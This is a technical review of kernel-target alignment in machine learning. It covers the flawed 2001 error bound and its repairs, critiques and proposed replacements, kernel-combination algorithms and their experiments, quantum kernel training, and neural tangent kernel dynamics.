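With 20% of the data labelled, tuning produced the highest alignment on the labelled part and the lowest on the rest. Alignment on the rest was even lower than with the untuned kernel, which had scored 0.081 and 0.210. Alignment can be overfitted like any other training objective, so *Optimizing Kernel Alignment over Combinations of Kernel* (Kandola, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, 2002) adds regularisation to make the gain carry over to test data.

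### The 2001 error bound and its faulty step

The classifier in the 2001 error bound is the expected Parzen window classifier, which is what the Parzen window classifier becomes with unlimited data. It labels x by the sign of

f(x) = E[y′k(x, x′)],

where the expectation is over a random example (x′, y′). Cristianini and colleagues state that, with high probability, its error rate is at most 1 − Â plus terms that vanish as the sample grows. Without the sampling terms, the claim is

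error ≤ 1 − A.

The proof divides f by the root mean square similarity, s = √E[k²], to get g(x) = f(x)/s. The expected value of the margin y·g(x) is E[yy′k(x, x′)]/s, which is A. If g(x) always lies between −1 and 1, a correctly classified example has a margin of at most 1 and a misclassified one at most 0. The average margin A then can't exceed the fraction of correct classifications, which gives the bound.

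The mistake is in the supposition. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x)| ≤ √E_x′[k(x, x′)²],

where the average runs over x′ only. This is the average of one row of the squared kernel. The proof treats it as if it were no larger than s², the average over all rows, but some rows are above average unless all rows are equal. Cortes and colleagues pointed this out in their 2012 work.

The step fails, for example, with two classes of equal size in which ordinary examples have similarity 0.25 to each other within a class and −0.25 across classes. Suppose one example in 10,000 is a prototype, whose similarity to ordinary examples is 0.5 within its class and −0.5 across classes. Then s is about 0.25, but f is about ±0.5 at a prototype, so g is about ±2 there.

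The faulty step holds whenever the rows of k² have equal averages, so Cortes and colleagues are too strict when they add that it can hold only if k² is constant. In the earlier four-point example, the squared similarities range from 0.04 to 1, yet every row averages 0.43.

### The repaired bound

The repair by Cortes and colleagues keeps the argument and measures how uneven the rows are. They use the centred kernel and define

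Γ = max over x of √( E_x′[K_c(x, x′)²] / E[K_c²] ).

Γ is at least 1, and equals 1 when all row averages are the same. Let h(x) = E[y′K_c(x, x′)]/√E[K_c²], the centred counterpart of g. For equal classes its average margin is ρ, and Cauchy–Schwarz now gives |h(x)| ≤ Γ. Correct examples contribute at most Γ to the average and misclassified ones at most 0, so ρ ≤ Γ(1 − error), or

error ≤ 1 − ρ/Γ.

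A few unusual examples can make this bound too loose to be useful. In the population with prototypes, ρ is almost 1 and the classifier makes no mistakes, but Γ is about 2, so the bound only guarantees an error rate below about 0.5, which is no better than random guessing.

That loss comes from the method of proof. The inequality error ≤ 1 − A is in fact true for every kernel, for a reason that the 2001 proof did not use: cᵀKc is never negative. Take a population of N equally likely points with kernel matrix K, and split the label vector as Y = C + W, where C keeps the labels of the correctly classified points and W those of the misclassified ones, with zeros elsewhere. Misclassified points have margins of at most 0, so WᵀKY ≤ 0. Since WᵀKW ≥ 0, it follows that WᵀKC ≤ 0 as well. Therefore

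YᵀKY ≤ CᵀKY ≤ CᵀKC ≤ λ₁ × (number of correct points),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Dividing by Nλ₁ shows that the fraction of correct points is at least the operator-norm version of alignment. That version is never smaller than A, because λ₁ ≤ ‖K‖_F. The same steps work for K_c when the classes are equal, and they give error ≤ 1 − ρ with no Γ. The 2001 paper thus had a wrong proof of a correct inequality.

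Cortes and colleagues prove two companion results. One uses the unnormalised centred alignment ρ_u = E[yy′K_c(x, x′)]. If no centred feature vector is longer than R, then |E[y′K_c(x, x′)]| ≤ R² for every x, and the same counting argument gives

error ≤ 1 − ρ_u/R².

The other concerns regression, where the aim is to predict y as a number. The average of h² is at most 1, so

E[(y − h(x))²] = E[h(x)²] + 1 − 2ρ ≤ 2(1 − ρ).

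Γ does not appear because squared error depends on the average row and not on the largest.

The theorems for ρ also require the labels to average zero, a condition Cortes and colleagues do not state. Without it, the regression bound fails in their own two-cluster example. When 90% of the points are in one cluster, ρ is 1 and the bound is 0, but h(x) equals y minus the average label, so its squared error is 0.64. For classes with probabilities p₊ and p₋, the average margin of h is 4p₊p₋ρ, which should replace ρ in the classification bound. With a 90/10 split, this margin is at most 0.36.

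### The bounds on four points

Let the four points from earlier be the whole population, each with probability 1/4. Every row of the squared centred kernel has the same average, so Γ = 1. Every centred feature vector has squared length 0.45, so R² = 0.45.

| | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.980 | 0.140 |
| Bound on error, 1 − ρ/Γ | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Bound on error, 1 − ρ_u/R² | 0.22 | 0.89 |
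| Actual error | 0 | 0 |
| Bound on squared error, 2(1 − ρ) | 0.04 | 1.72 |
| Actual squared error | 0.0004 | 0.74 |

The bound is nearly exact for the first labelling, but for the second it allows an error rate of 0.86 when the actual rate is 0. High alignment is sufficient but not necessary for this classifier to do well.

The last column is zero because the four points are the only possible inputs here, and the Parzen window classifier's training set includes all of them. A point's similarity of 1 to itself outweighs its similarity of 0.8 to a neighbour with the opposite label, so f has the correct sign, though it is only 0.05 times the label. When the classifier predicted each point from the other three, it got all four wrong under this labelling.

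The error bound is lower than the 0.5 expected from random guessing only if ρ is above 0.5. The tuned alignments in the 2001 experiments were between 0.2 and 0.35 on the labelled data, which give error bounds of 0.65 to 0.8 before adding sampling terms. At these alignments, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a classifier will do better than chance, however accurate it actually is.

### Why the guarantee does not cover trained models

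The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, namely the centred Parzen window classifier. A support vector machine uses the same kernel but chooses different weights, so its error can be lower or higher. Suppose the only feature is a position on a line, with all negatives at 0, half the positives at 1 and the other half at 9. The centred Parzen window classifier puts its boundary at 2.5, midway between the class means, and misclassifies the positives at 1, which are a quarter of the population if the classes are equal. A support vector machine puts the boundary at 0.5 and makes no mistakes. On noisy data with a weak penalty, however, a support vector machine can choose weights that fit the noise, and the proof does not limit this.

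Kernel ridge regression comes closer to having this guarantee. It can choose the function h, so with unlimited data and a small enough penalty its squared error cannot be much above 2(1 − ρ). With limited data it may overfit, and limiting that requires a separate argument. Cortes and colleagues give one for kernel ridge regression on a learned combination of kernels, showing that replacing one training example changes the predictions only slightly, which limits the gap between training and test error. This stability bound does not depend on the value of the alignment, so it is not evidence that higher alignment means lower error.

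The bound also does not apply to a fully trained neural network. It covers the Parzen window rule, which a linearised network computes exactly, with the NTK as its kernel, if it starts with zero output and takes one gradient step on squared error. Further steps change the weights on the training examples, and in an ordinary network they change the kernel too.

*Pseudo-Bayesian Learning with Kernel Fourier Transform as Prior* (2018) proves bounds on how well a kernel will align with unseen labels, but stresses that they do not extend to the predictor trained with that kernel. Other work is less careful. *Predicting Open-Hole Laminates Failure Using Support Vector Machines With Classical and Quantum Kernels* (2024) cites concentration and generalisation as the reasons alignment indicates how well a kernel separates classes. *A Multiclass Quantum Aligned Centroid Kernel* (2026) states that higher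 alignment is associated with better kernel-based classifiers, but applies the score to a rectangular table of similarities between examples and class centres, which none of these proofs cover.

Kandola and colleagues report theoretical and experimental evidence that raising alignment lowers the error of standard classifiers. The experiments in the original 2001 paper by Cristianini and colleagues gave weaker support. Tuning alignment on the breast-cancer data produced a "very slight" improvement in a support vector machine's test error, and they checked this only with a Gaussian kernel.

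### Low alignment with low error

Alignment is the average margin of the expected Parzen window classifier, whereas the error rate is the fraction of margins that are negative. The average can be low either because every margin is small and positive or because large positive and negative margins cancel. Balcan and Blum base their critique on this difference in *On a Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions* (2006).

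Balcan and Blum imagine a similarity function that gives every two examples of the same class a similarity of at least 0.2 and draws the similarities between classes at random from −1 to 1. Suppose the within-class similarity is exactly 0.2 and the classes are the same size. Each example then has an average similarity of 0.2 to its own class and 0 to the other, so comparing the two averages classifies every example correctly once there is enough data. The version of their theorem in Balcan, Blum and Srebro (2008), *A Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions*, guarantees an error of at most 1%, with 99% probability, from about 2,100 examples of each class. Yet the function's alignment is only 0.23. (Balcan and Blum give 0.2 for the unnormalised score, but at these exact values it is 0.1.) The function is not a valid kernel, but the averaging rule does not need one.

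Their second example has almost the same alignment as the first. Three quarters of the positives are at +1 on a line and the rest are at −1, and the proportions are reversed for the negatives. The similarity of two points is the product of their positions. The alignment is 0.25, but no classifier that relies on this similarity can be more than 75% accurate. An alignment of about a quarter is therefore compatible with both perfect classification and an unavoidable error rate of 25%.

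A positive score also guarantees little by itself. If same-class pairs are more similar than other pairs by γ on average, Balcan and colleagues guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 3γ/128. In the second example, γ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.488.

Nguyen and Ho (2008), in *An efficient kernel matrix evaluation measure*, object that perfect alignment requires all points in a class to share one feature vector and the two classes' vectors to be exact opposites. They also show that a kernel without negative values, such as the Gaussian, cannot exceed A = 0.71 when the classes are the same size. Centring removes the need for opposite vectors and the 0.71 limit, as the two-cluster example showed.

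Another of their objections still applies after centring. Spreading the data out parallel to the class boundary doesn't change a support vector machine's margin, but it increases ‖K_c‖_F and so lowers ρ. A construction in Balcan and colleagues' 2008 paper shows how large this effect can be. Each example has three features. The first is 0.1 times the label. The second is also ±0.1 and matches the sign of the label for 96% of examples. The third is ±0.99 with a random sign. The first feature alone separates the classes perfectly with margin 0.1, but the third dominates the kernel, so ρ is only 0.019.

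Parzen-style classifiers and support vector machines also behave differently on this construction. Srebro (2007) showed in *How Good Is a Kernel When Used as a Similarity Measure?* that a kernel with margin γ can have a smaller margin when used as a plain similarity score, in the worst case proportional to γ². With the three features above, the expected Parzen window classifier is still always right, but its smallest margin is 0.0008. Balcan and colleagues prove that reweighting the examples with weights between 0 and 1 cannot raise this margin. Standard guarantees require a number of examples proportional to one over the squared margin, so the drop from 0.1 to 0.0008 multiplies that number by about 15,600.

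### Proposed replacements

Balcan and Blum's alternative requires most examples to be more similar to their own class than to the other, on a weighted average that may ignore unhelpful examples. Every kernel that separates the classes with a large margin meets this condition, with the loss of margin just described, so the condition, unlike high alignment, does not exclude kernels on which a support vector machine does well. However, it requires only that suitable weights exist, and does not provide a way to find them. Cortes and colleagues replied in *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms*, the 2010 forerunner of their work on centred alignment, that this notion could be used to combine kernels if it could be computed from a finite sample. Their reply is fair for the weighted condition. The unweighted condition, which the 0.2 example satisfies, is as easy to estimate as alignment, but some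 kernels with a large margin fail it.

Nguyen and Ho propose a score, F, that takes as little computation as alignment. They project the examples onto the line through the two class means, add the standard deviations of the two classes along that line, and divide by the distance between the means. Unlike alignment, F ignores spread in other directions. A smaller F is better, because some flat boundary has a training error of at most F²/(1 + F²).

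The test of F covered nine standard datasets, each with four kernels (linear, cubic, Gaussian and hyperbolic tangent), and used a support vector machine's cross-validated error as the reference. F gave the kernel with the lowest error an average rank of 1.67. Uncentred alignment gave it an average rank of 3.00, worse than the 2.5 expected from a random ordering, although nine datasets are too few to show that it is worse than chance. The test did not include centred alignment, so the results don't show how much of the failure came from the lack of centring.

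F does not distinguish between the two labellings of the four points in the table, whereas alignment at least ranks them correctly. Under both labellings, the members of each class project to the same spot, so F and the bound on training error are both 0. Predicting each point from the other three still fails under the second labelling, which a bound on training error cannot reveal.

Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026) assert that centred alignment is known to correlate poorly with classification accuracy, and propose replacing it with a measure that only requires similar examples to share a class. For kernel regression, the theory in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) agrees with alignment when the kernel equals the label kernel, because the test error then falls as fast as possible. For other kernels, the error at each sample size depends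 on how the label energy is distributed over the eigenvectors, and alignment loses this information by summing the distribution into a single number.

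## How well does alignment choose and combine kernels?

An alignment score can rank kernels usefully even if it does not guarantee a low error rate for any of them. Combining kernels requires a weight for each one, not just a ranking, and every weight is another opportunity to fit chance patterns in the labels.

### Choosing from a list or a family

Suppose a support vector machine needs one of 20 widths for its Gaussian kernel and one of 10 penalties. Five-fold cross-validation over every combination trains 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 classifiers. Selecting the width by alignment instead takes one pass over each of 20 kernel matrices. Alignment does not depend on the penalty, so choosing the penalty for the selected width by cross-validation takes another 50 training runs.

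The number of training runs that alignment saves grows quickly with the number of kernel parameters. Hubregtsen, Wierichs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training Quantum Embedding Kernels on Near-Term Quantum Computers* that trying p values for each of r parameters takes about pʳ training runs, which is a million for ten values of six parameters. Alignment is a smooth function of the kernel's entries, so gradient ascent can adjust all six parameters at once.

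Four points on a line show how alignment changes with the kernel width. The points are at 0, 1, 4 and 5, with the first two labelled +1 and the last two −1.

| Width σ | A | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

At σ = 0.3 each point is similar only to itself, and both scores are low. At σ = 10 all four points look almost identical, so A is low, but centring removes their shared similarity and ρ stays high. Of these four widths, A is highest at σ = 1 and ρ at σ = 2. The centred score is also safer for selection on real data, as the five-dataset correlations showed.

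The concentration bound implies that choosing one width from a short list carries little risk of overfitting. Extending the bound to an infinite family would require covering numbers, which measure how many effectively different kernels the family contains. Cristianini and colleagues did not carry out this extension. The size of the family matters because a sufficiently flexible one includes kernels that reproduce the training labels, and such a kernel has a training alignment of 1 even if the labels are random.

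### Reweighting the eigenvectors

The 2001 algorithm searches a very flexible family. It keeps the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_m of the kernel matrix and replaces the eigenvalues with new weights αᵢ:

K_new = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

If all the labels are known, the alignment of this matrix is

A = Σᵢ αᵢ(vᵢ·Y)² / (m√(Σᵢαᵢ²)),

and the weights that maximise it are proportional to the label energies (vᵢ·Y)². The maximum is √(Σᵢ(vᵢ·Y)⁴)/m. The old eigenvalues have disappeared from the solution. Whatever the original kernel treated as prominent, the new one emphasises only the patterns that agree with the labels.

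In practice only some of the labels are known. Cristianini and colleagues therefore compute K on all the examples, labelled and unlabelled, but measure each eigenvector's agreement with Y only on the labelled ones. Since the eigenvectors also have entries for the unlabelled examples, the new weights change the similarities involving those examples too. Learning that uses the inputs it will later have to label is called transduction.

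The four points from the first section show how this can go wrong. Let point 1 have the label +1 and point 3 the label −1, and leave points 2 and 4 unlabelled. The original kernel gives points 1 and 2 a similarity of 0.8 and points 3 and 2 a similarity of 0.2, so it correctly puts point 2 with point 1. Now take these eigenvectors:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Agreement with the two labels |
|---|---|---|
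| ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 0 |
| ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| ½(1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.2 | 1 |

Two patterns fit the known labels equally well, so the algorithm weights them equally, although the original kernel gave one of them seven times the weight of the other. Alignment on the labelled pair rises from 0.555 to a perfect 1. But the similarity between points 1 and 2 falls from 0.8 to 0, and so does the one between points 3 and 2, which leaves no basis for labelling point 2 at all. (The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.2 are tied, so other perpendicular pairs in the same plane would also serve. With the pair used in the first section the damage is milder.)

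On real data Cristianini and colleagues averaged over 20 random splits. The tuned alignments appeared earlier as evidence of overfitting, and setting them beside the values for the untuned linear kernel shows where the algorithm helped:

| Share labelled | Breast cancer, labelled part | Breast cancer, rest | Ionosphere, labelled part | Ionosphere, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.076 → 0.228 | 0.092 → 0.219 | 0.207 → 0.240 | 0.240 → 0.257 |
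| 50% | 0.075 → 0.242 | 0.084 → 0.181 | 0.210 → 0.257 | 0.216 → 0.202 |
| 20% | 0.072 → 0.273 | 0.081 → 0.034 | 0.227 → 0.326 | 0.210 → 0.118 |

Alignment always rose on the labelled part of the data. On the rest of the breast-cancer data, it more than doubled when 80% or 50% of the labels were known, but fell by more than half when 20% were known. Cristianini and colleagues understate the weakness of the Ionosphere results by calling them "less conclusive". The only gain outside the labelled part was 0.017, well within the standard deviations of 0.083 and 0.059, and alignment fell on the other two splits.

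They also found that the Parzen window classifier did better where alignment was higher. Alignment measures this classifier's average margin, so this classifier is the easiest to improve by raising alignment. The support vector machine gained very little.

### Weights for several kernels

The more common problem is to combine a few given kernels K₁, …, K_p into a weighted sum Σₖ μₖKₖ. Cristianini and colleagues gave the basic reason to expect this to raise alignment. If two matrices of equal length both have alignment a with the labels and alignment c with each other, their sum has alignment a√(2/(1 + c)) with the labels. With a = 0.4 and c = 0.2, this is 0.52. The gain is larger when the kernels are less aligned with each other, and it disappears when c = 1 because the two matrices are then identical.

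Kandola and colleagues optimised alignment over the kernel weights, but needed cross-validation to set the regularisation strength. In 2004 Lanckriet and colleagues showed that maximising uncentred alignment over non-negative weights is a convex problem with quadratic constraints, which standard software can solve. They also proposed a one-stage alternative that does not use alignment and learns the weights and the support vector machine together by optimising the machine's objective.

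According to *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, no earlier method had consistently and significantly beaten the uniform combination, which gives every kernel the same weight. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed two alternatives. Each uses centred alignment to find the weights, then trains an ordinary support vector machine or kernel ridge regression on the combined kernel.

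Their simpler algorithm, align, scales the kernel matrices to the same length and weights each one by its own ρ. It sets each weight independently of the other kernels, so adding nine near-copies of a mediocre kernel gives that kernel about ten times the influence.

The other algorithm, alignf, sets the weights jointly. Let aₖ = YᵀKₖY for each centred kernel matrix, and let M be the p × p table of inner products between the centred matrices. The alignment of the combination is then proportional to

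μᵀa / √(μᵀMμ).

If negative weights are allowed, alignment is maximised at μ ∝ M⁻¹a. This is the same formula as for least-squares regression, with the kernel matrices as predictors and the label matrix as the target, and M⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the predictors. However, a sum with negative weights may not be a valid kernel, so alignf restricts the weights to be non-negative. It minimises vᵀMv − 2vᵀa over v ≥ 0, a quadratic program with one variable per kernel, and rescales the solution v to get μ.

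### Two kernels, worked through

Let K₁ and K₂ be centred matrices of length 1, with ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, and let c be their alignment with each other. M has ones on its diagonal and c elsewhere, so

M⁻¹a ∝ (0.6 − 0.4c, 0.4 − 0.6c).

align always uses the weights 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives the alignment of the combined kernel under each method:

| c | Uniform | align | alignf | M⁻¹a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
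| 0 | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.600 | 0.615 |

When the kernels do not overlap, align and alignf agree. At c = 0.5, align produces a kernel slightly worse than K₁ alone because it gives K₂ more weight than its separate contribution justifies, while alignf reduces K₂ to a fifth of the total weight. Above c = 2/3, the closed form gives K₂ a negative weight, which helps if K₂ mostly repeats the part of K₁ unrelated to the labels. alignf allows only non-negative weights, so it gives K₂ a weight of zero.

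The 2001 algorithm fits the same scheme. Its base kernels are the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ, which are perpendicular to one another, so when all labels are known, M is the identity and M⁻¹a equals a, the list of label energies. The algorithm differs from later uses mainly in having up to one weight per example.

### The 2012 experiments

Cortes and colleagues tested the algorithms on the five datasets mentioned earlier, with six to eight Gaussian kernels each. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset except Ionosphere, which has only 351. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, they trained on three folds, chose the regularisation on the fourth and tested on the fifth. The one-stage baseline was the method of Lanckriet and colleagues for classification and a similar method based on kernel ridge regression for the regression tasks. Errors are root mean square errors for regression and percentages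 of misclassified examples for classification.

| Dataset | Uniform | One-stage | align | alignf | ρ, uniform | ρ, alignf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematics (regression) | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| Ionosphere (regression) | 0.479 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.444 | 0.246 | 0.278 |
| German | 25.9% | 26.0% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 0.089 | 0.093 |
| Spambase | 18.7% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 0.138 | 0.146 |
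| Splice | 15.2% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 13.9% | 0.122 | 0.124 |

alignf has the lowest error on all five. The gain over the uniform combination is about 17% of the error on Kinematics and between 4% and 9% elsewhere. Cortes and colleagues tested the differences with paired t-tests at the lenient level of 0.1, and found alignf significantly better than the uniform combination everywhere except on Spambase. For align, the improvement was significant on three datasets.

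These gains are real but modest, and it is not obvious that alignment explains their size. On Splice, the error fell by 1.3 percentage points while ρ rose by only 0.002, much less than its standard deviation of 0.011. The table also lacks a baseline for the best single Gaussian kernel chosen by cross-validation, which is what most people would otherwise use.

Overfitting was a smaller danger here than in 2001, with at most eight weights and several hundred training examples. The other experiment had many more weights. It used product reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, 2,000 of each, and built one kernel from each of the 4,000 most frequent two-word phrases. The kernel for a phrase has that phrase's count as its only feature, so align weights a phrase by the squared correlation between its count and the label. The results for telling positive reviews from negative ones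 were:

| Reviews | Uniform | One-stage | align | ρ, uniform | ρ, one-stage | ρ, align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 25.8% | 28.6% | 24.3% | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| DVDs | 24.3% | 29.2% | 21.4% | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Electronics | 18.8% | 23.8% | 16.6% | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Kitchen | 20.1% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.070 |

align again beats the uniform combination in every row, and it did so when the task was to predict the star rating as well. It sets 4,000 weights, but each depends on one phrase only, so there is no joint fit that could use thousands of weak phrases to match the training labels. Cortes and colleagues left alignf out of this experiment because it gives most phrases a weight of zero, which does not generally help with kernels of this type.

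The one-stage method has a higher alignment than the uniform combination on three of the four review types, but a higher error on all four. On the kitchen reviews, alignment rose by half, from 0.039 to 0.058, and the error rose by 3.5 points. The one-stage method also discards most of the phrases, which evidently raises the error more than the better alignment lowers it. So a higher alignment did not mean a lower error, even with the data held fixed and with the centred score.

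Cortes and colleagues also tried learning the kernel weights and the predictor jointly, with alignment as part of the objective. On the Kinematics and Ionosphere datasets, this did not significantly improve on alignf, and after tuning, the weights were nearly the same as alignf's. They recommend alignf because it has fewer settings to tune.

### Training a quantum kernel

Much of the current work that uses alignment as a training objective concerns quantum computers. A circuit U(x) acts on n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and puts them in a state that depends on the input x. The state is a vector of 2ⁿ complex numbers and plays the part of the feature vector. The usual kernel is the squared overlap of two such states:

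k(x, x′) = |⟨φ(x′)|φ(x)⟩|².

To estimate the kernel value for x and x′, one runs the circuit for x, then the circuit for x′ in reverse, and measures the qubits. The kernel value is the probability that every qubit reads zero. Each run gives only one measurement outcome, so estimating each entry of K takes many runs, called shots. The rest of the procedure, including the support vector machine, runs on an ordinary computer.

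The circuits often have dozens of adjustable rotation angles, too many for a grid search. Hubregtsen and colleagues proposed training the angles by gradient ascent on kernel-target alignment, estimated on batches of as few as four examples, and fitting a support vector machine only at the end. They tested this on small two-dimensional datasets in a noiseless simulation. For each dataset, they drew three or five random settings of the angles, measured the test accuracy of each, and started training from the one with the lowest accuracy.

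| Dataset | Points | Qubits | Worst untrained | Best untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 60 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Zero or not (digit images) | 30 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One or not (digit images) | 30 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Symmetric donuts | 120 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Symmetric donuts | 120 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Training always improved on the worst untrained setting, but a new random draw usually would too. Against the best untrained setting, which is a fairer comparison, training won three times, tied once and lost once. The improvement on the checkerboard dataset is hard to attribute to chance, since no random setting did much better than guessing. The other datasets are too small to support strong conclusions. Hubregtsen and colleagues call the method a heuristic for good classification and do not claim that it guarantees an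 improvement.

Every entry of K needs its own circuit, so the number of circuits grows with the square of the number of examples. *Quantum-Efficient Kernel Target Alignment* (2025) reduces that number with the Nyström approximation, which compares each example with a limited set of reference examples and estimates the rest of the matrix from those comparisons.

### When all the similarities are the same

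A more serious obstacle appears as the number of qubits, n, grows. Thanasilp, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Exponential concentration and untrainability in quantum kernel methods* that, under fairly common conditions, the kernel values for different pairs of inputs approach a fixed number μ, with a spread that shrinks exponentially in n. K then approaches a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and μ everywhere else.

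For balanced labels, YᵀKY becomes m(1 − μ) regardless of which examples have which label, so the alignment no longer depends on the task. If μ is close to zero, A is about 1/√m, the value for a kernel under which each example is similar only to itself.

Thanasilp and colleagues give a simple example in which the qubits don't interact. Each of n input values, drawn uniformly from −π to π, sets the rotation of one qubit. The kernel is a product of n factors cos²((xₖ − x′ₖ)/2), whose average is (1/2)ⁿ and whose average square is (3/8)ⁿ. For 20 qubits, the average kernel value is about 0.000001 and the standard deviation about 0.00005. With 1,000 shots per pair, the estimate would be exactly zero for nearly every pair. More shots help slowly, because the estimate's error falls only with the square root of their number.

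In this example the kernel concentrates because the measurement requires all n qubits to match at once. Circuits flexible enough to spread the inputs almost evenly over the space of states also cause concentration, as does hardware noise, which gets exponentially worse with circuit depth. Comparing the qubits one at a time avoids the joint measurement, but the resulting kernel also concentrates if the circuit entangles the qubits strongly.

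Training by alignment does not necessarily avoid exponential concentration. Thanasilp and colleagues show that the alignment can itself concentrate as the angles vary, in which case the measurements do not reveal which change of angle would raise it. They also found that concentration depends on the data, since the kernel values did not concentrate exponentially when they encoded handwritten zeros and ones with a shallow circuit. Recent proposals try to avoid concentration by changing the kernel's design. *Concentration-Free Quantum Kernel Learning in the Rydberg Blockade* (2025) uses the physics of strongly interacting atoms, and *Local and Multi-Scale Strategies to Mitigate Exponential Concentration in Quantum Kernels* (2026) compares inputs through smaller groups of qubits.

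### Quantum kernels against tuned classical ones

The simplest remedy is to multiply the inputs by a small number before encoding them, so that the states stay close together. This number acts like the width of a Gaussian kernel. *Empirical Evaluation of Quantum Kernel Methods for Classification* (Bhalgami, 2026) found that tuning it raised accuracy by 0.12 on synthetic data and 0.34 on real data, more than any difference between quantum and classical kernels in the study. After tuning, quantum kernels were statistically indistinguishable from a tuned Gaussian kernel on all four real datasets. They also still require a lot of computation, because 10,000 examples make 50 million pairs and each pair needs its own circuit.

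Other comparisons are no more favourable. In *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (2026), classical kernels won on eight of nine datasets. The exception was a dataset on which the classical kernels scored barely above chance. In the best case, training the circuit narrowed the gap, reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.968 on breast-cancer data, just short of the classical result. *A Versatile Variational Quantum Kernel Framework for Non-Trivial Classification* (2025), which also trains circuits by alignment, cites an earlier benchmark in which such training was competitive only in isolated cases. The review *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026) concludes that quantum kernels rarely show a consistent advantage over carefully tuned classical kernels, and attributes some of the reported advantages to unequal tuning.

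*Matched but Not Better* (2026) measured both alignment and performance on six clinical datasets. Without tuning, the variance of the quantum kernel's values on breast-cancer data fell from 0.0072 with 4 qubits to less than a millionth with 12. With a tuned scale, the 12-qubit kernel did about as well as a Gaussian kernel, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989 against 0.994. A small scale makes the quantum kernel smooth and close to a classical kernel. Its centred alignment with the best-matching Gaussian kernel was between 0.75 and 0.82.

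The quantum kernel was less aligned with the labels than the Gaussian kernel on all six datasets, but the classifiers performed about equally well. Choosing by alignment would have selected the Gaussian kernel every time, but this would have made little difference to performance. The comparison is loose because the alignments come from one fixed setting of each kernel, while the classifiers used settings tuned for each fold.

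## How is alignment related to training speed and test error in theory?

If a linearised network starts with zero output, YᵀΘY determines how fast its training loss begins to fall. Its link to test error is looser. A high YᵀΘY is necessary but not sufficient for a good value of a well-known generalisation bound.

### How the training error shrinks

Stack the parameter gradients at the m training inputs as the rows of a matrix J, so that Θ = JJᵀ. In a linearised network J stays fixed. Let r be the residual, meaning the labels minus the current outputs, and let δY be its value before training. Gradient descent with learning rate η on half the sum of squared errors changes the parameters by ηJᵀr. The outputs then change by ηJJᵀr = ηΘr, so each step turns r into

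(I − ηΘ)r.

This multiplies the component of r along each eigenvector vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, and the components do not affect one another. After t steps the sum of squared errors is

L_t = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ·δY)².

If Θ is the four-point kernel from the first section, η = 0.5 and the initial outputs are zero, each step multiplies a residual component with eigenvalue 1.4 by 0.3 and one with eigenvalue 0.2 by 0.9. After five steps, the residual is 0.2% of its original length for the labels (1, 1, −1, −1) and 59% for (1, −1, 1, −1).

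Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that an ordinary two-layer network follows the same formula arbitrarily closely if it is wide enough and its initial outputs are small enough. This explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, because random labels have about the same energy on every eigenvector, including the many with small eigenvalues.

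For a small learning rate, the first step lowers the loss by

L₀ − L₁ ≈ 2η δYᵀΘδY,

and Deshpande and colleagues therefore use δYᵀΘδY as a simple estimate of training speed. The estimate covers only the start. Once the strong components have gone, the speed depends on the weak ones, which contribute almost nothing to δYᵀΘδY.

Centring would be a mistake here, because a network with a large constant component in its kernel quickly learns to give every input the same label, and the uncentred sum correctly includes this learning. Scale still matters, because a network with larger gradients needs a smaller learning rate. If η exceeds 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Θ, the error along the corresponding eigenvector grows at each step. If every network has a learning rate proportional to 1/λ₁ and initial outputs of zero, the estimated fall in loss, as a share of the initial loss, is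 proportional to YᵀΘY/(mλ₁), which is the operator-norm version of alignment.

### When the labels can replace the residual

Alignment uses Y, but the dynamics depend on δY. The two are the same if the initial outputs are zero. Writing f₀ for the vector of initial outputs,

δYᵀΘδY = YᵀΘY − 2YᵀΘf₀ + f₀ᵀΘf₀.

The middle term averages to zero over random initialisations if flipping the sign of every output-layer weight gives an equally likely network, because the flip turns f₀ into −f₀ and leaves Θ unchanged. The last term does not depend on the labels, so it doesn't affect the ranking of labellings for one network, but it can change the ranking of networks.

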